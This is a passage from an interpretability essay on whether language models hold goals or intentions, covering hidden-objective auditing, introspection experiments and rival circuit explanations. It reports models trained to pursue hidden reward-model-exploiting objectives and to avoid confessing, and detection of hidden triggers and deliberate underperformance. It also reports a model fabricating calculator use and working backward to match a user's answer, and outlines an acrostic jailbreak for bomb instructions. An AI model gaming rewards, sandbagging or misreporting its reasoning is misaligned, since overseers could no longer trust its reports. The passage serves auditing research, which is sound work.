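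In the chocolate example, most of the support for "chocolate" came from features that respond to recipes in general and promote the word directly. The features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly, but suppressing them was enough to change the answer. Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had produced a fixed tendency to mention chocolate alongside the more general mechanism.

### Finding an objective without knowing what it is

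Lindsey and colleagues knew what they were looking for. Marks and colleagues also ran a blind test, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. Success in the early audits depended heavily on access to the model's training data, where an investigator could come across the fictional study.

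Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI agents investigate the model using a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two copies of a model, one trained to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. With it, the agents could discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in reward models, even without access to its training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't help, since they revealed features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them.

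The descriptions also varied by layer. Those of activations from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. Perhaps the general aim is easiest to detect before the model turns it into a specific response.

The copy that writes the descriptions started out as the model under investigation, however, so its weights already contained the fictional study. When it mentions Oxford, it may be drawing on those weights as well as on the activation. The descriptions also contain many false details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites another team's finding that nearly every description includes a claim that the surrounding text contradicts. More training doesn't reliably fix this, since Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*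 that it can eventually make the tool worse at some auditing tasks. The descriptions are best treated as leads for an agent to check by questioning the model.

Examining activations has helped less on a wider range of models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent try to identify them. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to generate many texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models and lowered it slightly on the models trained most robustly against confessing. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports better results for models trained to answer questions about activations. These models beat other interpretability methods at uncovering secrets, and on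 two of three tasks they did at least as well as the best methods that only question the target.

Part of the variation comes from how researchers plant the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several methods to train small models to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the models they trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. A detector's success on deliberately altered models may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would find goals that emerge in ordinary training.

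Many of these planted behaviours also aren't clearly goals. A model that always flatters people might be trying to win their approval, or it might just have learned a style of writing. An investigator who reports "it flatters users" has identified the behaviour in either case.

### One state or many habits

The two cases call for different searches. If a model has a single state that drives many behaviours, researchers may be able to find that state in conversations where the model isn't doing anything wrong, as they could with the features for reward-model biases. Suppressing the state should weaken all the behaviours together, including some no one has thought of yet. A single state is also more worrying, because a model with a general goal can find new ways to achieve it.

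If a model has a collection of habits instead of a goal, there may be nothing to find in its activations until a situation triggers one of them. A probe trained on one habit could miss the others, and removing that habit would leave the rest. But if its usual methods stopped working, such a model should keep using them, while a model with a goal would try others.

Real networks seem to fall in between. The maze network tracks the cheese in at least 11 channels, which is compatible with having one goal. Its switching between the cheese and the corner differs from this duplication because the target itself depends on the situation. In the model that pleased its grader, a general mechanism and a habit both promoted the word "chocolate", so the model could still recommend chocolate after the general mechanism alone was removed. Training it to stop recommending chocolate could also leave the goal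 intact.

Comparing a model with a reference model might find behaviours that no one has thought to look for. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models' activations differ. The second model has had no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so a large difference suggests something unusual. The method has detected hidden triggers and deliberate underperformance on tests. But it needs a prompt that sets off the behaviour, and a difference in activations doesn't reveal the model's goal.

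## How could an intention be told apart from a prediction?

When researchers decode a model's next rhyme or topic from its activations, they may be finding a prediction rather than an intention. A language model learns by predicting text, so if it expects a line to end on "rabbit", it needs some representation of "rabbit" whether or not it intends anything.

The same sentence can express a prediction or an intention. Someone who says "I'm going to miss the train" may be predicting it because the traffic is bad, or may have decided to stay for dinner. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), distinguished the two by how the speaker would justify them. A speaker justifies a prediction with evidence that it will come true, and an intention with reasons for doing the thing.

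Intentions are harder to tell apart from predictions in a language model, because the model's predictions produce its text. Unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the weather, a model's expectation that it will write "rabbit" can help cause it to write that word. So to count as an intention, a representation has to do more than cause the outcome it represents.

### The shopper and the detective

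Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists could be identical. But as Michael Thompson explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. A prediction works like the detective's list and an intention like the shopper's.

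Bratman was more interested in what an intention does between the decision and the action. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he argues that intentions are distinct from desires and beliefs, partly because people can settle on one of several options that they find equally attractive. An intention also rules out conflicting intentions. Someone who knows there isn't time to both play basketball and finish a paper today can still want to do both, but it would be irrational to intend both. As in the earlier example of spending May in Lisbon, an intention guides the choice of means and resists reconsideration, although new information can reopen the question.

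Anscombe might have objected to looking for intentions inside anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she seems to explain intention without treating it as a mental state, and some of her followers hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. One difficulty for them is that when someone intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn, it is hard to say what makes that route the person's aim without mentioning a state of mind. Researchers can use the shopping-list test whether or not intentions are mental states, since it concerns how a system responds to a mismatch.

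Each mark of an intention suggests something to measure in a network:

| Mark | What to look for |
|---|---|
| It settles the matter | When several outcomes are about equally likely, the activations favour one before the model begins |
| It guides the choice of means | Changing the represented outcome changes the earlier steps so that they lead to the new one |
| It excludes conflicting plans | The model doesn't prepare for two outcomes that can't both happen |
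| A mismatch counts as a mistake in the action | When something pushes the text off course, the model corrects the text and keeps the represented outcome |
| It resists reconsideration | Irrelevant changes leave the outcome in place, but a good reason to drop it removes it |

### Has the model settled on anything?

The planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku fit the settling criterion poorly. Without interference, the second line of the carrot couplet sometimes ended on "rabbit" and sometimes on "habit". The activations at the newline were the same every time, because the model hadn't yet sampled any of the second line, so they can't have settled which word would end it.

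Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, and he knows it. Aiming at both is still sensible because it improves his chances of hitting one, but he can't rationally intend to hit both. A model that has "rabbit" and "habit" features active at the newline is similarly preparing for two endings when it can use only one.

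Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found better evidence that models settle on a choice. They gave models eight vague requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 responses to each. For all eight requests, the instruction-tuned model repeated the same topic across its responses much more often than the base model did. They conclude that tuning makes a model commit to a topic before it writes its first token. But a strong habit of choosing one topic would produce the same result, even if the model hadn't committed to it beforehand.

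They then forced responses to begin with a particular topic and measured how uncertain the model was about each later token, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where the *p*s are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain. If the response began "Haggis is", the tuned model was less certain over the next few hundred tokens when the request had been to think of a food than when it had been to describe haggis. The same happened with all eight topics, and the base model showed the opposite pattern. This suggests that the tuned model had been prepared for some other food. It doesn't show that the preparation was an intention, since a forecaster whose forecast has just failed would be less certain too.

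Tuned models also seem to treat their own text differently from text they are only reading. Each of five models was more certain of what came next in its own responses than in other models' responses to the same prompts. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and in an untuned version of OLMo-3 32B. We would expect this extra certainty if a model were following a plan, but also if it were only more familiar with its own style.

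Better methods for reading activations won't by themselves distinguish an intention from a prediction. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite a 2025 finding that a model's activations before it responds reveal the response's length, its multiple-choice answer and how confident it will sound. An accurate prediction of the response would contain the same information.

### The word the model disowned

Anscombe thought that people can say what they are doing intentionally without looking to see. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models have something similar. Each trial went as follows:

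1. Lindsey showed the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word it thought about when reading it.
2. Instead of letting the model answer, Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its reply.
3. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident.
4. In other runs, Lindsey added a direction for "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the inserted reply.

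The direction came from Claude Opus 4.1's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", minus the average for other words. Adding it made the model more likely to accept "bread" as its own word. In one example, the model also made up a plausible reason why the word had come to mind.

Lindsey used 50 sentence-word pairs and had another model judge whether each reply disowned the word. He tested nine publicly released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the others showed a smaller effect. These comparisons use the layer and intervention strength that worked best for each model, so they overstate how well a typical intervention works.

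Two controls rule out some less interesting explanations. Any disturbance might have made the model more agreeable, so Lindsey compared the results with runs that added a direction for an unrelated word. Adding the "bread" direction later, while the model read the question of whether it had meant the word, didn't have a similar effect. The model's judgement therefore depends on its activations from before the inserted word.

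Lindsey suggests that the model checks the word against its earlier "intentions" instead of working out afresh what it would have said. If so, the model behaves a little like the shopper, treating the word as the mistake. But the earlier activations could equally contain a prediction. Lindsey also describes them as the model's prior predictions of the next token, which count as intentions because the model writes what it predicts.

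The model may have used neither an intention nor a prediction. The direction was added throughout the sentence, so it could have made the sentence seem related to bread. The model could then accept "bread" as a reasonable answer without recalling what it had been about to say. Lindsey checked that models could still copy the sentence under this kind of interference, but accurate copying doesn't rule out an association with bread. Adding the direction only at the last token before the reply would be a better test, since that is where the model chooses its answer.

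### Is it only noticing something odd?

In a related experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the answer was complete, they replaced what the model's attention heads could retrieve from the question with what the heads would have retrieved from a different question.

In one version, the model had freely chosen a food, and the replacement came from "Describe haggis". The model could then wrongly report that someone had written the start of its answer. This worked for all eight topics, though the researchers had to try making the change at different moments. In the other version, someone really had inserted an opening about haggis. Across the five topics they tested, the model gave a 56% to 99% probability that this had happened before the researchers made the change. Afterwards,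 it gave a probability below 1% for four topics and 16% for the fifth.

They also checked whether the verdict came from a general surprise signal. They had found directions in the activations that track how unexpected the latest token was and how uncertain the model is about the next one. Changing the retrieved information only along these directions did not change the verdict, while changing the rest of it reproduced the whole effect. So the verdict wasn't based just on the token being improbable.

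However, the replacement changed both the question and any choice of topic the model had stored there. Anyone who saw the question "Describe haggis" followed by an answer about pizza would suspect something was wrong, even without knowing what the writer intended. The researchers could avoid this problem by using two vague questions, worded slightly differently, that lead the model to different foods. Neither would mention a food, so a change in the verdict could only come from the model's own choice.

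Most other follow-ups concern a different experiment in Lindsey's study, which asked models whether they noticed a concept that researchers had injected into their activations. Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and in 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also found no false reports, and found that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. A forum post, *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, reports a failure to replicate the result on that large open model, but it tested only two concepts.

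Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, with no change to its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told how to tell the two apart. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises a simpler possibility, that interference makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey's use of unrelated words makes this explanation unlikely for the disowned word.

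The objection from Singh and colleagues is harder to answer. A mechanism that checks whether a word fits the earlier activations would lead the model to disown "bread" in an ordinary run and accept it once those activations were related to bread. The mechanism wouldn't need to represent that the model had intended anything. This matters for claims about self-knowledge, but less for whether the model had an intention, since a dog can intend to fetch a ball without having any thoughts about its intentions.

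### Working backward from a suggested answer

The evidence that models choose means to reach an outcome is stronger. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, which gave 4.

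In the attribution graph, the 0.8 came from the user's answer. Features for "4" and "5" led to features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted the "8" in "0.8". The model was about to write a multiplication by 5, and it used that step to work out what number should come before it. The written text alone looks like ordinary calculation, and 0.8 even looks like sensible rounding of the true value, which is about 0.755 in radians.

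The researchers compared this with a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate. The graph for that problem ran from 64 to its square root, 8, and the user's suggestion played no part. When they gave the model the cosine problem without a suggested answer, it wrote that it was using a calculator, which it didn't have, and they found no sign of a calculation in the graph. They think it was guessing, though the graph could have missed something.

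The researchers tested the difference in two ways. First, they suppressed the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. Second, they changed the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the written working consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. On the square-root problem, the model always reached the correct answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way.

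This is good evidence that a represented outcome guided an earlier step, and the step required doing arithmetic rather than just finding a phrase that suits a rhyme. The researchers don't know why the model used the suggestion, because their graphs don't explain where attention heads read from. They also designed the problem with a good idea of what they would find, so the result is weak evidence of how often models do this.

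Working backward from a suggested answer could still be prediction. Worked solutions usually end at the answer someone has given, so a model might expect this one to end at 4 and infer the missing number from that. To find out, researchers could insert "0.7" as the cosine and let the model continue. If the model only expected the answer to be 4, it should now expect 3.5. If it was aiming for 4, it should try to get there another way, perhaps by "correcting" the cosine or rounding generously. Researchers would need to try several suggested answers and inserted numbers, since a model might also correct 0.7 because it recognised an error.

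### Would the model stick to it?

Claude 3.5 Haiku fairly clearly shows one mark of an intention, since the outcomes it represents guide its choice of earlier steps in both the couplet and the cosine problem. Llama-3.1-70B may settle on topics in advance. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sometimes treat a word as a mistake because it doesn't fit their earlier activations. No single model has shown all of these marks, and the evidence that any of them resists reconsideration is very limited.

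Persistence alone isn't enough to tell an intention from a prediction, as another example from Lindsey and colleagues shows. A user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make one. The model put the word together letter by letter, and the researchers found no representation of the whole word. It then began to give instructions, and refused only when it started a new sentence. Partway through the first sentence it was still fairly likely to back out, but soon afterwards it almost always carried on to the end of the sentence. Asking it not to use punctuation made the trick work somewhat better.

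According to the researchers, the model continued because it was keeping its sentence grammatical, though someone reading the output might think it was determined to finish. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, distinguishes an intention's inertia, a passive tendency to continue, from its stability, which includes being ready to reconsider when there is good reason. The model had inertia without much stability, because it continued to the end of the sentence despite having a very good reason to stop.

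The model that learned to please its grader is a more promising case, because the features for its hidden objective were active in every conversation the researchers tested. But that objective looks more like a standing goal than an intention to do a particular thing at a particular time.

A test for resistance also has to check whether later tokens use the "rabbit" features at the newline. Those features will still be there at the end of the line, whatever the model writes in between, because adding text after a token doesn't change a transformer's activations at that token.

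Researchers could force the second line to start with words that suit neither "rabbit" nor "habit", such as "The farmer's wife", and measure how often the model still ends the line with one of them. They could then suppress the features at the newline to check whether those features caused this. In other runs, they could interrupt the poem after the newline with an instruction not to mention animals. If the features were working as an intention, the model should still end the line with "rabbit" after the awkward opening, but not after the instruction.

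## Can several different circuits explain the same behaviour equally well?

Even if the "rabbit" features at the newline passed both of those tests, a different circuit in the same model might pass them too. Researchers could then say they had found a basis for the plan, but not the only one. They have already found rival explanations for behaviours much simpler than planning, though some of these conflict less than they seem to.

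### Every circuit in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One of them computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They tried to explain it in two ways. The first was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts that always gave the right answer. They then labelled each neuron with a logical operation that matched how it responded to the neurons feeding into it, such as "and" or "or". This produced 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

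The second way was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, using the interchange interventions described earlier. The researchers tried only two algorithms, but 159 ways of matching them to the neurons passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one.

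These counts exaggerate the disagreement, however. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. One neuron in that circuit has its highest activation when both inputs are 0 and its lowest when both are 1. Each label has to be either 0 or 1, so there are two places to draw the line:

| Inputs | Activation | Label if the line is low | Label if the line is high |
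|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | Highest | 1 | 1 |
| One 0, one 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both 1 | Lowest | 0 | 0 |

With a low threshold, the neuron computes "not both", and with a high threshold it computes "neither". Both descriptions are correct. The neuron roughly counts the 1s in its input, so a label with three values would cover both.

Other interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. A later neuron might compute "not both, or neither", or it might just copy "not both". The two would give different results only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which is impossible. Treating such labels as equivalent reduces the 24 interpretations to six.

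The number of circuits is harder to explain away, and logic puzzles aren't the only tasks with many valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 in just the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. But even if part of a network can do a task by itself, the full network may not rely on that part.

### Two circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, 2026) found a similar problem in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They used sentences like the earlier one about John giving a bottle of milk to Mary, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". After finding one circuit, they searched for another, with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

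The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the model's total. Both were right every time, but they shared only 96 connections. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found this way is one of many valid realisations, and that researchers shouldn't call it the mechanism for the task.

Other results from the same study suggest that the two circuits have more in common than their small overlap implies. Removing the first circuit left more than 90% of the second in place, but the remaining model picked the right name only 46% of the time. The second circuit therefore does not take over when the first is removed. The few connections they share may be crucial, or the rest of the model may interfere.

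Some evidence suggests that the shared connections are crucial. Three of the 11 form a path from the input through the first MLP to an attention head and then to the output. These three alone gave the right answer 86.7% of the time, and removing them from the full model cut its accuracy from 100% to 31.2%.

Chen and colleagues reply that no single connection is essential. Removing any one of the three made almost no difference. They also found accurate circuits that used none of them, after separating the prompts that name the giver first from those that name the giver second. But separating the prompts makes the task easier, because the right answer is then always the second name in one group and always the first in the other, so a circuit could succeed without working out who is giving the milk.

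The test was also easy to pass, since a circuit only had to score one name above another. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to do the task with circuits that had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% under the first requirement and 34% under the second. Two circuits can therefore seem equally good when the test measures only a small part of what the model does.

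The number of alternatives also seems to depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined three families of language models and tested every subset of each group of neurons that a study would normally report as a circuit. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is relevant to the carrot couplet, where the model was divided between "rabbit" and "habit". The study also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activations with ones from other inputs.

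### A mapping that does the work itself

An interchange test needs a mapping that specifies which activations correspond to each variable in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any mapping is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every network that does a task can be perfectly matched to every algorithm for that task.

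Suppose the algorithm for the milk sentences has one hidden variable, which records whether the giver was named first. If so, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer. The activations therefore identify the input, and anything the algorithm works out from the input can also be worked out from them.
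2. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, but there are more real numbers than any list can hold. A mapping can therefore translate a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, each of which identifies the input by itself. One of these can stand for the hidden variable.
3. An interchange intervention replaces that number with the one from another input. This usually creates a combination that no input would produce, so the mapping is free to translate it back into any activations at all.
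4. Use the algorithm to work out what the answer should be after the swap. Then have the mapping translate the new combination into activations that make the network give that answer.

Repeating this layer by layer gives a mapping that passes every test, because whoever built it used the algorithm to fill in the answers. We therefore can't learn from the perfect score how the network does the task.

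Besides the assumptions in the first two steps, the proof requires that some activations at each layer lead to each possible answer, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that it already does the task. Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable for language models. They also prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies what the first step assumes, if it computes with unlimited precision. Real computers round their numbers, so nobody could use the proof's exact mapping.

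Less extreme mappings can also mislead. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on Pythia, a family of open language models, and it matched the algorithm perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. On a different task, however, the mapping scored only about 50% for an algorithm that stores a copy of one of the inputs. The proof guarantees that a mapping exists, but training may not find it.

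### Waking a dormant direction

Patching only one direction in the activations is a much simpler intervention, but it can also produce a false result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues, describes an illusion that can arise when the patched direction combines two others: one that varies with the feature but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but is normally dormant.

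Suppose two numbers at the newline behave like this:

- The first is 1 in a poem that will end on "rabbit" and −1 in a poem that will end on "night". Nothing later in the network uses it.
- The second would make the model write "rabbit" if it were 1, but it is 0 in both poems.

The activations are therefore (1, 0) for the first poem and (−1, 0) for the second. Researchers who patched both numbers from the first poem into the second would see no effect, because only the unused number would change. But suppose they patch only along the diagonal direction (1, 1), so that the second poem matches the first in that direction and keeps its own value in every other. The calculation is

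(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the model writes "rabbit". The researchers have set off a mechanism that neither poem was using, although they seem to have found the plan. They would discover this by comparing the result with a patch of the whole activation, or by checking whether the second number ever reaches 1 in ordinary poems.

Méloux and colleagues report that a 2024 reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued, among other things, that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the model. This is a good reason to keep using the method for steering, but it doesn't support the claim that a direction is the model's plan, because that claim is about what the model does when nobody interferes with it.

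### Readable features in an untrained network

Claims about plans often depend on a feature dictionary, the set of features that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns. Researchers commonly judge a dictionary by having a language model label each feature, then scoring how well the label predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these scores don't distinguish a trained network from one with random weights.

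A random network still carries information about its input words, so a dictionary could contain a clear feature for "rabbit" even if the network had learned nothing. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to compute with a concept. The same study cites a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so two laboratories might describe the same activations differently.

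The evidence from the carrot couplet is stronger because it doesn't depend only on labels. Suppressing the features changed which words the model wrote and how it led up to them, and a random network couldn't write the couplet at all.

The attribution graphs used in that research leave out parts of the model's computation, so they could miss another explanation. A second route to "rabbit" could run through the error nodes or depend on where the attention heads read from, and the graph would show only the first route.

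The case studies also have a selection effect, because they come mostly from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which the method gave satisfying insight. Behaviours with one clear path are probably easier to understand than those with several overlapping paths, so the published circuits may make models look simpler than they are.

### Allowing only simple mappings

Restricting the mappings allowed between network and algorithm is one way to avoid Sutter and colleagues' result. Philosophers faced a similar problem decades ago, when Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any object runs almost any program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) define running an algorithm relative to a set of permitted mappings, and they think the choice of mappings should depend on the explanation's purpose.

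Most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether the objects in two pairs have the same relation, so a pair of different shapes goes with a pair of different faces. Researchers couldn't match the expected algorithm to separate groups of neurons, but could match it after rotating the activations in a hidden layer. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and the mapping's score roughly followed the model's ability.

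The restriction might exclude some real mechanisms. Small recurrent networks sometimes store sequences non-linearly, though in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model that stored a variable in an algorithm this way.

The triviality result doesn't apply to most of the planning experiments, because they use at most linear mappings. Replacing all the activations at the newline requires no trained mapping, and steering only adds a direction. But restricting the mappings to linear ones doesn't prevent the patching illusion, which can occur with a single direction. It doesn't guarantee a single explanation either, since Méloux and colleagues found many matches without transforming the activations.

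### Testing on new inputs

A stricter test requires an explanation to work on inputs that were not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their flexible mapping on different names, it no longer worked on the random network. It still worked perfectly on the trained network, where a linear mapping also did fairly well. This suggests that the flexible mapping's earlier perfect score on the random network depended on names it had seen in training.

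Researchers can't run a test like this on the XOR network, because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise. A language model has vastly more, so fewer explanations should pass. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations in networks that had to learn several functions at once, although going beyond four functions did not noticeably reduce the number further.

Some of the evidence for planning meets this requirement. Maar and colleagues tested their steering directions on first lines they hadn't used to calculate the directions, and the "green" feature that redirected the carrot couplet came from another poem. Success on new poems makes coincidence unlikely. But if two circuits work on every new poem, testing more poems of the same kind won't help to choose between them.

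### Choosing the better explanation

Scientists often have to choose between theories that fit the same data, and they judge them by more than accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) collects the virtues that philosophers of science look for in a theory and uses them to assess four interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification (bringing many facts under one explanation) and general, law-like principles.

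Unification favours the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme, because a planned word at the newline explains three findings. The "rabbit" features were active there, suppressing them led the model to write "a powerful habit", and injecting "green" worked there but nowhere else. If the "rabbit" features reflected only an association with carrots, the second and third findings would each need a separate explanation.

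Simplicity is a less reliable guide. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. In their experiments, simplicity never singled out one explanation. A simple explanation can also be wrong if the network has redundant parts. Two circuits that both include a planned word at the newline will explain the couplet about equally well.

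### Accepting more than one

Perhaps researchers don't need a single explanation. Descriptions at different levels don't compete, so a model can be planning a rhyme and multiplying matrices at the same time. Two circuits can also be active in the same run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer simultaneously while the model reasons step by step. If a plan works like that, each circuit is only part of its basis.

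This doesn't settle every case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose. They point out that classical mechanics also has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient, and engineers who only want to control a model could do the same.

Several different circuits could pass the tests without undermining the claim that a model planned its rhyme. The claim would be safe if they all represented "rabbit" at the newline and used it to choose the words leading up to the rhyme, even if they used different attention heads. It would be in doubt if, in another passing circuit, the newline stored only a sound and the model chose the word later. The two kinds of circuit would imply different results in some experiments, such as steering the newline towards one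 of two words that share a sound, as Maar and colleagues did with "night" and "light".

Researchers could adapt Chen and colleagues' search to look for such a rival. They would search for a circuit that matches the model's probabilities throughout the second line of many poems, while penalising circuits that use the planned-word features at the newline. If thorough searches kept failing, that would be good evidence that the model needs those features. If a search succeeded, researchers would have to find an intervention for which the two circuits predict different lines, and try it on the full model.
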